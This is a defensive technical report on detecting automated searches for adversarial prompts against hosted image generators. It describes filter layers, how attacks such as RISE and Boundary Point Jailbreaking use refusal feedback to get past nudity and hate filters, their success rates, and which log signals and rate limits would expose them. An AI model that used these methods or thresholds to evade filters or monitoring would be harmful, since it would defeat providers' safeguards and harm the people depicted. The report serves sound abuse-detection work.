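# Detecting automated searches for adversarial prompts on hosted image generators

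## How hosted image generators filter requests and how prompt searches use the answers

A hosted image generator is an image model that people can use only through a provider's website or programming interface (API). The user sends a prompt, a written description of the picture, and the service returns an image or a refusal. OpenAI, Google, Black Forest Labs and Stability AI all run such services, and all prohibit some kinds of images. Google Cloud, for example, prohibits sexually explicit images, hate speech and intimate images of people who did not consent. Providers enforce these rules with filters, which some attackers try to get past by automated trial and error, using a program that sends many candidate prompts, checks which ones succeed and builds the next batch from those. Because the model runs only on the provider's computers, every attempt reaches the provider, and a provider that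 keeps records can look for this pattern.

### The path of one request

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) is a red-teaming study, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It describes three layers of defence on current commercial services. A classifier checks the prompt, the developers have trained the image model to avoid prohibited content, and a second filter checks the finished picture.

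The prompt filter runs first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, which covers the release before the current Images 2.6, describes two checks at this layer. A language model refuses requests that break the usage policy, then a separate "safety reasoning model" examines all the text and any picture the user has uploaded for editing. The front layer was simpler in 2023, when OpenAI's *DALL E 3 System Card* listed refusals by ChatGPT, prompt classifiers and blocklists. A user whose prompt fails at this layer gets a message and no picture. In the service described by Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, the message is the status "Request Moderated", which means that the filter stopped the input before processing began.

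If the prompt passes, the image model may still refuse it. Google's model then usually returns a short text reply saying that it cannot make unsafe images, and the API returns the code STOP, which also marks an ordinary completed answer. A provider that counts only the blocks made by its filters would miss this refusal. The model may also draw something tamer than the user asked for. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call such protections internal safeguards, in which developers change the model's parameters or features so that its pictures move away from the prohibited content.

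The image filter checks the finished picture before the user receives it. When it flags a picture, Black Forest Labs returns "Content Moderated" and Google's API returns a finish reason such as IMAGE_SAFETY. Stability AI either blurs the picture or prevents its generation. In *API Issue*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked for six pictures of a goth-themed aerobics show on television, described in the prompt as non-sexual, and got none. The API returned an error with the code "moderation_blocked", the stage "output", the category "sexual" and a request number for complaints. The same developer reports that a request can also return fewer pictures than requested, with no explanation for the missing ones. OpenAI allows up to ten images per request, so a log that records one outcome per request will miss these partial refusals.

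A refusal often identifies the layer that blocked the request and the kind of content that triggered it. Google's published list of support codes, for example, has separate codes for sexual content in the prompt and in the image. Imagen, another of Google's image models, has an optional setting that adds confidence scores for each safety category, according to Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*. The delay before a refusal can also indicate which layer blocked the request. The fastest of OpenAI's Images 2.6 models needs about six seconds to make a low-quality picture, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026), so a refusal that arrives much sooner probably came from the prompt filter. How much a provider can reduce these leaks depends on how it words and times its responses.

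A refusal, for the purpose of detection, is any answer in which a filter or the model withholds the image, whatever form the answer takes. A blurred picture counts, and so does a polite text reply. A harmless picture does not count, even if the user wanted a prohibited one, and this turns out to matter a great deal. OpenAI ran a set of prompts that it had designed to produce violating images through its whole system. With the larger of the two Images 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts gave a safe picture, 21.9% ended in a block and 1.09% gave a violating picture. The mix depends heavily on the subject:

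| Category of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Violating picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |

Someone searching for prohibited sexual images would, on these figures, run into refusals nearly all the time. Someone after political deepfakes would mostly receive harmless pictures, and their account would look much cleaner. (These are OpenAI's own figures for a fixed test set that its automated system labelled. They describe neither ordinary traffic nor a real search, in which the prompts change in response to the answers.)

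### Adversarial prompts and prompt searches

A prompt that openly asks for a prohibited picture is usually easy to stop. An adversarial prompt is worded so that it gets past the filters and still produces an image that breaks the provider's rules. A prompt that passes the filters but produces a harmless picture is of no use to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that the defences they surveyed worked fairly well against prompts containing explicit words but less well against prompts without them.

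An attacker who has a copy of a model can study its internals and calculate which changes to a prompt will help. Nobody outside the provider can do this with a hosted image generator, so an attacker has to send prompts and learn from the answers. Researchers call this a black-box attack.

A prompt search automatically sends candidate prompts, scores the answers and uses the scores to choose the next candidates. One common form is evolutionary search, which is much older than image generators and has many legitimate uses. For example, suppose someone wants a picture of a blue apple, but the generator keeps making apples red because it learned from millions of photographs of red and green ones.

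1. The search starts with a population of, say, twenty different prompts that all describe a blue apple in some way.
2. It sends each prompt to the generator and scores the picture. The score might be the share of the fruit's surface that is blue, with a zero if an image classifier does not recognise an apple at all.
3. It selects the five prompts with the highest scores and drops the rest.
4. It makes variations on the five: it changes a word here, reorders a phrase there, or joins the first half of one prompt to the second half of another, until there are twenty again.
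5. The new twenty are the next generation. The search goes back to the second step and repeats until some prompt scores high enough or the budget runs out.

No step requires knowing why the generator tends to produce red apples. The best image in the first generation may be only a red apple in bluish light, but it scores slightly higher than the others, so the search derives later prompts from the one that produced it.

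A search for adversarial prompts uses the same loop with a harder test, since the filters have to let the prompt through and the picture has to show the prohibited content. The searcher's own software judges the picture and can be wrong. When Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored the output of earlier attack methods with a judge that they had checked against human labels, one run fell from a 100% success rate to zero because its optimiser had learned to exploit a faulty classifier. A provider can therefore receive the full traffic of a search that produces no violating images.

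Image generators are partly random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time, and a single failure is weak evidence about the prompt. Kharlapenko and colleagues therefore sent every prompt three times and took the best of the three scores. Each request to the generator under attack is a target call, so a search that repeats prompts makes more target calls than it has prompts.

### Why the search depends on the answers

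Without the answers, the loop above is just guessing. As a rough example, suppose that six words in the apple prompt matter, that each has ten possible wordings, and that only one combination gives a properly blue apple. Blind guessing among the million combinations takes about half a million tries on average. But if the score rises a little whenever one of the six words is right, the search can settle the words one at a time, in at most sixty tries. Real prompts are less tidy, because words interact and scores are noisy, but the gap is so wide that even a much less efficient search would need far fewer tries than guessing.

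The arithmetic assumes that the answers are graded. A search gains no information if every answer is "no", and there is experimental evidence that this is a real obstacle. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran an image model on their own machines behind OpenAI's moderation filter so that they could tighten the filter without changing anything else. They tested an earlier method that trains an attacking model from its successes. Under a permissive setting, an automated judge counted 13.0% of images as violations. The same attacker scored 0% under the strict setting. Training it against the strict setting from the start also produced a score of 0%, which the researchers attributed to successes being too rare to learn from.

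That result alone could have two explanations, because a stricter filter both blocks finished prompts and leaves the search with fewer successes to learn from. A second observation favours the latter explanation. Another method, which was given human-written prompts to start from, found a few violations under the strict setting, but these came mostly from the starting prompts and hardly at all from anything the method had learned.

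Prompt searches can still succeed against strict filters. RISE, the researchers' own method, is an evolutionary search, and on DALL·E 3, Google's Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2, up to 13% of its prompts produced a violation that human reviewers confirmed. It gives credit for partial successes, which restores some of the gradation that refusals remove. It also evolves general strategies for writing prompts, where older methods revise individual prompts, so two prompts from the same search may share a strategy but few words. Both features still depend on scoring the service's answers, and this need for answers exposes the search. Strict filters seem to increase the number of answers it needs.

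### Judging one request or a history

The layers described so far check each request separately. Neither the prompt filter nor the image filter uses the account's history, such as forty similar prompts that failed in the last hour. A filter that lets through 1.09% of hostile prompts works quite well against someone who tries once, but much less well against someone who tries a hundred times. If every attempt were an independent draw at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9891^100, or about 67%. The attempts are not independent, because some prompts never work and others work often. This makes success less likely for a naive attacker and more likely for one whose program can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

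Stateful detection judges a request together with earlier requests. In the blue apple example, each of the twenty prompts in a generation is innocent, and so is each picture, so a filter that checks them one at a time flags nothing. But when one account sends two hundred prompts for the same blue apple in an afternoon, and each batch resembles the best of the previous one, the whole sequence looks like a search.

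The sequence is hard to see among so much other traffic. CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* gives OpenAI's figure of about 4 billion images a week, or some 6,600 a second. The first phase of a RISE run has a budget of 2,500 target calls, less than one for every million of those images. That is too few to show up on a dashboard of total refusals, so the provider has to group requests by sender, time or content to find the search.

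Ordinary customers also produce sequences that resemble a search. Black Forest Labs advises customers to rephrase prompts that trigger moderation, and the developers in *API Issue* describe trying one version after another of pictures that seem unobjectionable. A similar prompt after a refusal is therefore normal, and a detector that treated it as proof of a search would flag many customers for following the provider's advice. A wrongly flagged user or request is called a false positive.

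Providers have said little about what they do with request histories. OpenAI's Images 2.5 card describes offline review for biological risks, in which automated systems and human reviewers look for "ongoing patterns of misuse" and sometimes suspend the account. OpenAI also lists attempts to bypass safety filters, and abnormal usage, among the reasons for an account warning. Both practices imply that the company keeps some record of earlier requests. Neither document explains whether it compares prompts with one another, which would catch a search whose individual requests look harmless. No public study appears to have tested stateful detection on image prompts. Existing experiments concern image classifiers and language models, and how well their results apply to image prompts is an open question.

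### The evidence a provider can keep

Each request can leave several kinds of record:

- **Prompt text**, together with any uploaded picture and the settings the user chose. Some services let customers adjust the strictness of the filter (Black Forest Labs offers a scale from 0 to 5), and that choice is part of the record.
- **Outcome**: an image, a refusal by a particular layer, or a technical error. The provider can also keep the filter's scores and the withheld picture, neither of which the user necessarily sees.
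- **Time** of the request and of the answer.
- **Account**, and sometimes the person behind it.
- **Payment data**, such as the card or billing address.
- **Network data**, such as the internet address from which the request came.

One account may represent thousands of people, because many requests come through a developer's application. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each end user with their image requests, so that misuse can be traced to an individual. Whether this works depends on the developer. A request printed in *API Issue* carries the identifier "image-editor-user", which appears to be a single label for everyone who uses the program.

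Black Forest Labs does not charge for moderated requests, so an account with nine hundred refused requests and ten successful ones pays for only ten pictures. Payment data may help show that two accounts belong to the same party, but only a log that keeps refused requests will show the failures, which make up most of a search.

All these records start with a request to the provider, so a search run entirely on public substitute models, like the one in *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026), leaves no trace in them until someone submits the finished prompt.

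## What a prompt search leaves in the request log

The best-documented recent prompt search on hosted image generators is RISE, which the AI security company White Circle published in September 2026. Kharlapenko and colleagues at White Circle describe its settings in enough detail to estimate what one run would look like in a provider's log. They counted successes because they were testing how well the attack works. A provider sees mostly failures, and it cannot tell which of its delivered images the search scored as successes.

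### One run of RISE

A run has two phases, evolution and exploitation. During evolution, the program makes up to 2,500 calls to the target image generator, looking for strategies that get it to return prohibited pictures. During exploitation, the program keeps the five best strategies unchanged and makes up to 1,500 more calls with new prompts based on them. At three calls per prompt, the full 4,000 calls contain only about 1,300 different prompts.

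The calls come in bursts. During evolution, the program works with three to five scenes and tries each new strategy on all of them. A first trial sends one prompt per scene, which makes 9 to 15 calls. If the strategy does noticeably worse than the one it descended from, the program drops it. Otherwise, the program runs a longer trial with several prompts per scene. Up to 15 requests from different lines of the search run in parallel, so the bursts overlap in the log.

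The main test was for nude pictures. A prompt counted as successful if human reviewers confirmed a violation in at least one of its three pictures:

| Service | Evolution (2,500 calls) | Exploitation (1,500 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.16% | 13.33% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 5.72% | 9.47% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 1.52% | 3.27% |

On GPT-Image-2 this comes to around 30 successful prompts out of 1,300.

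White Circle has since tested newer models and found ChatGPT Images 2.5 and Nano Banana 2.1 clearly easier to get past than their predecessors, according to Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, which draws on an Ars Technica report. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests* gives rates of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare. White Circle guesses that more capable models may be better at following odd instructions, or that the developers may have put capability ahead of safeguards, but it has no evidence for either explanation.

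A higher success rate leaves the provider less time. At 3.3%, the exploitation phase needs about 30 prompts, or 90 calls, for each success. At 7.8% it needs about 13 prompts, or 38 calls. Suppose a detector has to see a hundred requests before it can judge an account. It would then be about one success late in the first case and two or three late in the second. (This leaves out the evolution phase, which gives the detector a long head start if the attacker runs it on the same account. But Kharlapenko and colleagues found that strategies from one run are often useful in others, so somebody who obtains finished strategies could skip most of that phase.)

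It is unclear whether any provider noticed these runs. The paper mentions no warning or suspension and reports the nudity runs on all three services with their full budgets, so apparently nothing stopped them. However, it does not say how many accounts the researchers used or whether the providers had exempted them from enforcement. According to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026), White Circle passed its results to some AI laboratories through shared contacts, and OpenAI did not answer Ars Technica's questions. Watson reports that Google did not reply at first either. The signals below are therefore deductions from how the method works, and no provider has confirmed them from its own logs.

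### Volume and speed

A full run of RISE makes 4,000 calls, which is a lot for one person. DiffusionDB, a public log of prompts sent to the image model Stable Diffusion, holds 1.8 million interactions from 10,000 users, according to *Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024). That is an average of 180 per user, so a RISE run is about 22 times as large. But a company that has built an application on the provider's API may make 4,000 calls in a slow morning.

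Speed has the same weakness. At six seconds a picture, about the speed of OpenAI's fastest model, fifteen parallel requests would complete 4,000 calls in 27 minutes. Real runs may be much slower, since Kharlapenko and colleagues say the time depends mainly on the provider's response times and rate limits. Nobody types fifteen prompts at once, but an application with fifteen customers can send that many at once all day, and it may look to the provider like a single busy account.

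Small searches are harder to detect by request volume. MACPrompt, an attack from early 2026 that Kharlapenko and colleagues reproduced, used about 30 calls to the target model for each starting prompt. Someone who ran it on a single prompt would send no more requests than an enthusiastic hobbyist.

The provider's filters affect how many requests it logs for each successful attack. Kharlapenko and colleagues also rebuilt FGPI, a 2025 method that trains a prompt-writing model on the answers it receives, and ran it against an image model on their own machines. With a permissive filter, 1,444 calls produced 51 pictures that the automated judge counted as violations, or one in 28. With a strict filter, 1,550 calls produced three, or one in 517, which is about 18 times as many calls per violation.

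### Refusals

A search for prohibited pictures should run into many refusals, which are probably the first sign most people would look for. Kharlapenko and colleagues write that during evolution "most prompts fail or are blocked", but they do not say how many were blocked and how many failed by producing a harmless picture.

Their success rates at least put a ceiling on the refusals. The judge can only give a high score to a picture that the service has delivered. When RISE searched for hateful images on DALL·E 3, 69.9% of its prompts produced at least one picture that the automated judge counted as a violation. So at least 69.9% of the prompts got a picture back, and at most 30.1% can have met with three refusals out of three. The same reasoning gives at most 48.3% for hateful images on GPT-Image-2 and 45.1% for graphic violence on Nano Banana 2. (It does not matter here that human reviewers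 disagreed with the judge about many of these pictures, because a wrongly scored picture is still a delivered one.)

The upper limit on refusals is higher for single calls. A prompt needs only one picture from three calls to succeed, so the 69.9% success rate guarantees only that 23.3% of the calls returned a picture. The other 76.7% could all be refusals. For nudity on GPT-Image-2, the judge counted successes for only 2.32% of the prompts during evolution, so nearly all the calls could have been refusals. The high block rate for sexual prompts in OpenAI's own test of Images 2.5 suggests that refusals are very common for these prompts.

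A high share of refusals is good evidence that an account is trying to get prohibited images, at least sexual ones, but it doesn't distinguish an automated search from a person who keeps asking for nude pictures in plain words. A search for hateful or violent images may get enough pictures back that the account looks normal.

### Exact repeats

About two thirds of the calls in a RISE run repeat an earlier prompt word for word. Ordinary users also have reason to repeat a prompt, since another try may produce a better picture. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* (2023) lists prompts that many users of Stable Diffusion sent, so an identical prompt on two accounts is weak evidence that one party runs both.

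The regularity of the repeats is better evidence of an automated search than their number. RISE makes three calls for each prompt, whether the first one brings a refusal, a dull picture or a success. A person would presumably stop after a success and give up on some refusals sooner than on others, so the number of repeats would vary from prompt to prompt. A detector could measure that variation. It shouldn't look for exactly three repeats, because three is just a setting in RISE and another attacker may choose two or five.

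A search could ask for all three pictures for a prompt in a single request. A log that stores the prompt but not the number of pictures would then show 1,300 requests with no repeats.

### Families of related prompts

Prompt searches used to leave an obvious trace in the wording. SneakyPrompt, which Yang and colleagues published in 2023, changes a blocked prompt a few word fragments at a time, so its candidates tend to share most of their text. Kharlapenko and colleagues reran SneakyPrompt and matched its reported 100% success rate on the open model from the original experiments. On DALL·E 3, its success rate was 0%, as judged by both its own image classifier and human reviewers.

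RPG-RT, from 2025, also stays close to its starting material. It begins with prompts written by people, called seeds, and trains a language model to rewrite them. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared its output with that of RISE at about 5,000 target calls each. They measured cosine similarity, for which software turns each prompt into a list of numbers and compares the directions in which two such lists point. Two identical prompts score 1, and the score falls as their content diverges. The researchers also counted new word pairs, such as "blue apple", as a simple measure of variety:

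| Prompts compared | Mean similarity | Different word pairs per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| RPG-RT, same seed | 0.81 | 5.8 |
| RISE, same scene and same strategy | 0.64 | 22.9 |
| RISE, same scene | 0.54 | 17.9 |

RPG-RT, the older method, had similarity values from 0.51 to 0.98, with a median of 0.83. The average for a RISE scene is near the bottom of that range. A detector that linked prompts with a similarity above 0.75 would therefore find at least half of the RPG-RT prompts but would probably miss most of the RISE prompts.

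The cutoff would have to be lower, and how low it can go depends on how similar unrelated prompts are in ordinary traffic. A score of 0.54 stands out clearly if two unrelated prompts for, say, fantasy landscapes typically score 0.3, but hardly at all if they typically score 0.5. Kharlapenko and colleagues had no reason to measure this, since they were comparing attacks with each other. The typical score also depends on which software turns the prompts into numbers.

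The RISE paper says the system varies its wording because variety makes the search work better, rather than to avoid detection. In one experiment, the researchers removed the strategies and had the same program evolve individual prompts. The number of different word pairs per attempt fell by about half, and the success rate fell from 3.67% to 0.9%. These are single runs on the researchers' own test system, so the exact ratio means little. But if the effect is real, attackers will move towards varied prompts even against providers that never compare prompts with each other, and similarity of wording will keep weakening as a signal.

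During the evolution phase, the subject matter of the prompts changes much less than their wording. If the program spreads about 830 prompts evenly over three to five scenes, each scene gets between 170 and 280. Two prompts for the same scene may share few words and still describe much the same picture, so a provider that keeps the pictures, including those it withheld, may be able to recognize related prompts by comparing their pictures. Nobody seems to have tried this on RISE. During the exploitation phase, the program regularly replaces the scenes but keeps its five strategies fixed, so the prompts share a way of writing but no longer a subject.

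### What the account does after a success

All the signals so far could come from a program that sends a long list of prompts and ignores the answers. RISE's scores first affect the length of its bursts. A strategy that scores badly gets 9 to 15 calls, while one that scores well gets a longer trial straight afterwards. The scores also influence which strategy RISE varies next. A strategy that scored 0.1 above the median (on a scale from 0 to 1) is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one that scored 0.1 below, but its weight halves after it has been used once. RISE therefore returns to a high-scoring strategy a few times and then increasingly varies others. In the exploitation phase, it puts most of its calls into whichever of the five strategies keep scoring well.

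A provider would have trouble seeing a search's successes directly, since they are by definition pictures that its own filter passed. It could run a slower, stricter check on an account's pictures afterwards. The best-calibrated judge in the RISE study gives an idea of how well that would work. On 64 pictures from GPT-Image-2, 21 of which people had labelled as explicit, it found 71% of the explicit ones, and 68% of the pictures it flagged were explicit. Among ordinary pictures, where violations are far rarer, most of its flags would be wrong, so such a check makes sense for accounts that already look suspicious for another reason.

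A cruder version needs no judge. If the search is learning, a growing share of its requests should get past the filters. On DALL·E 3, the share of successful prompts rose from about 5% in evolution to 13% in exploitation, and the share of requests that returned a picture plausibly rose too. An honest customer who gradually learns what the filter blocks would show the same trend, over fewer requests.

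### A search that depends on being flagged

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, describes a search that should be far easier to see. It targets text classifiers that screen questions to language models, so its numbers transfer only loosely to image generators. The search looks for text that, when placed before a prohibited question, makes the classifier let the question through. It needed about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and about 800,000 against the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is 165 and 200 times as many as a full run of RISE. The queries cost only around $330 and $210, respectively.

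Part of the difference probably lies in the answers. RISE gets a picture back from some of its calls, and its judge can score a near miss at 0.5. The classifiers only revealed whether they had flagged the text. (There are other differences, such as the strength of the two defences and AISI's aim of finding one passage that works for many questions, so the feedback is unlikely to explain the whole gap.)

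When the classifier answers only yes or no, the search learns nothing from a test that is always flagged or never flagged. AISI's program therefore looks for tests that are flagged some of the time. If the chance of a flag is p, the answer carries on average −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits of information, which is 1 bit when p is one half, 0.29 bits when p is 5% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. A search of this kind therefore can't avoid flags without losing information. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the conference paper on the same attack, reports "a relatively large number of flags" during the search and gives no total in its abstract. Even if the classifier had flagged only one query in ten, 660,000 queries would have produced 66,000 flags.

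AISI ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans, and it expects that repeated flags would get a standard account banned. That seems very likely, but the experiment could not show how many flags would lead to a ban or how far the search would have got by then. AISI concludes that providers should look for suspicious patterns across many interactions and not rely only on checks of single ones. AISI says that Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed measures against this attack.

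The case for counting refusals is weaker for image generators than these figures suggest. A search that learns only from flags has to trigger them, but one that can score images also learns from harmless ones. It can therefore make progress with few refusals when the filters let most prompts through and the model produces harmless images. OpenAI's figures for political content roughly fit this situation.

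### Ordinary users who revise their prompts

Whether any of these signals is useful depends on how often ordinary people produce them too. *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems* covers users of Midjourney, a commercial generator, and the Stable Diffusion users in DiffusionDB:

| | Midjourney | DiffusionDB |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per session, mean | 10.25 | 13.71 |
| Prompts per session, median | 4 | 5 |
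| Words or phrases changed between consecutive prompts, median | 3 | 5 |
| Sessions per user, mean | 8.52 | 15.51 |
| Sessions per user, median | 2 | 9 |

Web search sessions are much shorter than image-generation sessions, averaging about two queries, with a median of one. People normally revise a prompt several times when they use an image generator, so a detector that treated five similar prompts in a row as suspicious would flag about half of all sessions in DiffusionDB if most of them stay on one subject.

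The averages are more than twice the medians, so a minority of sessions are very long. These sessions probably belong to a provider's keenest customers, whom a limit on session length would affect first. Even so, a session of 14 prompts is far shorter than a scene with 170 or more, and the number of prompts in a family looks like a better signal than their similarity. A person who changes three terms at a time may even produce prompts that are more alike than those of RISE, but the two results can't confirm this because the log study counted changed terms and Kharlapenko and colleagues measured cosine similarity.

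People also seem to improve their results less than an automated search does. *Capability-aware Prompt Reformulation Learning for Text-to-Image Generation* examined how picture quality changed as DiffusionDB's users rewrote their prompts within a session. The changes varied a lot, and most users found it hard to improve much on their first attempt, partly because the service gives little help with rewriting, according to the study. A long session with steadily improving results would therefore be unusual for a person, but a provider could use this sign only if it could measure the improvement. The study measured picture quality, which is not what a search for prohibited images tries to improve.

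Detection depends heavily on how the log is divided into sessions. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), a study of how people revise their Midjourney prompts, describes earlier work that started a new session after a 30-minute pause and argues that this does not separate prompts by scene. For example, someone who makes a birthday card and then a company logo within half an hour would have both in one session. Dividing by time keeps a fast search together, but it also combines everything a busy customer does. Dividing by subject separates the customer's projects, but it also splits the evolution phase of RISE into three to five sessions, each still very large.

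The same study did not use DiffusionDB because that dataset does not record whether a user upscaled a picture, meaning that they asked for a larger version. Upscaling is a useful sign that the user wanted the picture. A search program has to fetch every picture to score it, but it does not need to enlarge any. An account that makes thousands of pictures and never enlarges, edits or reuses one is a little suspicious, although many developers testing an application would look the same.

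The published figures from these logs describe how people revise prompts, but not how they behave after a refusal. Some people respond by repeatedly rewording harmless prompts, like the developers on OpenAI's forum, but it is unclear how common this is or how long they keep trying. DiffusionDB also dates from 2022, and many people now ask for changes in conversation, where a whole revision may be "make it darker".

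### People who ask outright

Most people who want a prohibited picture probably start by just asking for it. AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, collected some direct evidence with a honeypot, a decoy that records what visitors try to do. Its pages on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, offered image editing but never produced a picture. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, the pages received over 1,000 prompts and uploaded pictures in seven days. Of the requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or about 61% of the total, were attempts to undress a person in a photograph. Of these attempts, 95% targeted women and nearly 7% targeted children.

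People had little reason to word such requests cleverly. AI Forensics also sent one plain request for a topless version of a photograph to the nine most popular editing models on the site, and seven complied. A hosted image generator with working filters would usually refuse the same request, so its log would contain refusals from the start and plain wording throughout. It would often also contain an uploaded photograph of a real person, which RISE does not need because it uses written scenes.

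The honeypot shows what people ask for when nothing blocks their requests, but it shows little about what they do next, because the page never returns a picture and so visitors have no successful result to build on or refusal to work around. The press account also doesn't give the number of people who sent the 1,000 prompts, which could have come from several hundred visitors or from a few very persistent ones.

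In a survey that Google published in July 2026, 20% of respondents in the United States, Australia and the United Kingdom who admitted making nude pictures with AI said they did it for fun or as a joke, and about a third said they were experimenting, according to Infobae. People with these motives may well give up after a few refusals, although self-reported motives are not the most reliable evidence. Google also found that many such pictures circulate in private messages or stay in private cloud storage, so the log of the service that made them may be one of the few places where anyone could notice them.

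Mistaking such a person for a prompt search matters less than mistaking an ordinary customer for one, because the provider has grounds to act against the account either way. The appropriate action may still differ, since someone who uploads a classmate's photograph has a particular victim in mind, whereas a search may produce strategies that work for many people and subjects. Some people fall in between, asking outright and then rewording by hand when they are refused. At first their requests would look like a small search, and after a dozen prompts the log may not contain enough to tell the difference.

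### Signals in the three groups

The entries for prompt searches come mostly from the published settings of RISE and RPG-RT. Several other entries are marked "probably" because they are inferences, and no log study exists for them.

| Signal | Prompt search | Ordinary user | Person who asks outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 4,000 calls in a full RISE run; some older methods need about 30 per starting prompt | Median of 4 or 5 prompts per session, with a few very long sessions | Unknown per person; probably low if refusals put people off |
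| Share of refusals | Probably very high for nudity; can be much lower for hateful or violent images | Probably low, with occasional runs of refusals for harmless prompts | Probably very high from the first request |
| Exact repeats | Every prompt three times in RISE, whatever the answer | Common, but probably irregular | Probably a few retries after a refusal |
| Related prompts | Some 170 to 280 per scene in RISE's evolution phase; mean similarity 0.54 to 0.64, against 0.81 for RPG-RT | A handful, with 3 to 5 terms changed each time | Plain wording, often with an uploaded photograph |
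| After a success | More calls for the strategy that worked, then variations on it | Probably stops, enlarges the picture or changes the subject | Probably asks for more of the same |

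## Setting rate limits and query budgets

A rate limit caps the number of requests or images an account may have in a given time, whatever the requests contain. Unlike these signals, it doesn't require the provider to interpret its log. OpenAI says it sets limits to prevent abuse, share capacity fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API with traffic, which a prompt search doesn't need to do.

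### How a token bucket works

One common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket. (Its tokens are just counters, unrelated to the tokens into which language models split text.) Suppose a provider allows 5 images a minute, with bursts of up to 20:

1. A new account starts with 20 tokens in its bucket.
2. Each image the account asks for takes out one token, so a request for four images takes out four.
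3. If too few tokens are left, the service rejects the request, normally with the error code 429, and makes no image.
4. The service adds a token every 12 seconds until the bucket holds 20 again.

An account whose token bucket holds 20 calls and refills at 5 a minute can get at most 20 + 5t images in t minutes. A search of 4,000 calls therefore takes at least 796 minutes, compared with 800 under a flat cap of 5 a minute. The refill rate largely determines how long a big search takes, while the bucket size mainly limits bursts.

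A simpler method counts requests and resets the count at a fixed time. Google's daily quotas reset at midnight Pacific time, according to its *Rate limits*, so a customer can use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after. Google measures its spending limits over a rolling ten minutes, which avoids this.

The providers don't name their algorithms, but their documentation contains hints. The sample values in OpenAI's guide are a limit of 60 requests, 59 remaining, and one second until the limit resets, which match a token bucket that gains one token a second. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, divides a customer's requests per minute by 48 to get a cap per second, according to its *Rate Limits*. A customer therefore needs at least 48 seconds to use up a minute's allowance.

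### What to count, and for whom

A limit of 20 images a minute still allows 28,800 a day. Per-minute limits protect the servers from bursts but do little against a search spread over many hours. A provider can add a daily limit and require every request to pass both.

The provider must next choose whose requests to count together. A limit on each API key (the password a program sends with its requests) achieves little if customers can create more keys. Google counts by project, xAI by team, and OpenAI by organisation and project. All three methods count an application's end users together, so if one of ten thousand users runs an automated search, the others may start getting errors. OpenAI advises developers to cap each user's usage by day, week or month, and to block or manually review anyone who exceeds the cap. The provider can do this itself only if the developer sends a separate identifier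 for each user.

Counting requests can also give very different results from counting images. A search that gets three images per prompt from a single request, as OpenAI's *Image generation* guide allows, makes a third as many requests as one that requests each image separately. OpenAI's limits for its image models count images.

Finally, the provider has to decide whether failed requests count towards the limit. OpenAI counts unsuccessful requests towards its per-minute limit, but its warning is about programs that keep resending rejected requests, and it doesn't mention requests that its filters refuse. Refused requests should certainly count if the limit is meant to slow a search, since they may be most of the search's traffic.

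### Published limits and a 4,000-call search

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2* page listed limits of 20, 150 and 250 images a minute for its three paid tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, and no access for free accounts. In September, OpenAI still had five paid tiers, and its *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page listed 5 images a minute for the lowest. The Build limit matches the old second tier's, so new customers probably start with four times the old allowance, although the two lists are for different models.

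Google shows customers their limits for each model only after they log in. A customer on the lowest paid tier reports limits of 100 requests a minute and 1,000 a day for Nano Banana 2 in *Paid Tier 1 project, but Gemini API api_requests quota returns 0 (429)*, a post on Google's developer forum. xAI lists 6 to 100 requests a second for its image models, depending on the tier. But it also says that its tiers apply to text, embedding and voice models and that customers who want more images should contact sales, so it is unclear whether spending more raises the image limit automatically.

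At these limits, a full-sized RISE run of 4,000 calls would take:

| Limit | Time for 4,000 single-image calls |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, lowest paid tier in September: 5 images a minute | 13.3 hours |
| OpenAI, Build: 20 images a minute | 3.3 hours |
| OpenAI, Launch: 150 images a minute | 27 minutes |
| OpenAI, Grow: 250 images a minute | 16 minutes |
| Google, lowest paid tier (customer's report): 100 requests a minute, 1,000 a day | 2 to 3 days, depending on the starting time |
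| xAI, lowest tier: 6 requests a second | 14 minutes |
| Hypothetical limit of 100 images a day | 40 days |

A real run would take longer than the shortest times, because fifteen parallel requests at six seconds per image can produce at most 150 images a minute. The limits on OpenAI's two upper tiers and all of xAI's tiers would not slow the run. Google's daily limit is the only published or reported one that would delay it for more than a day.

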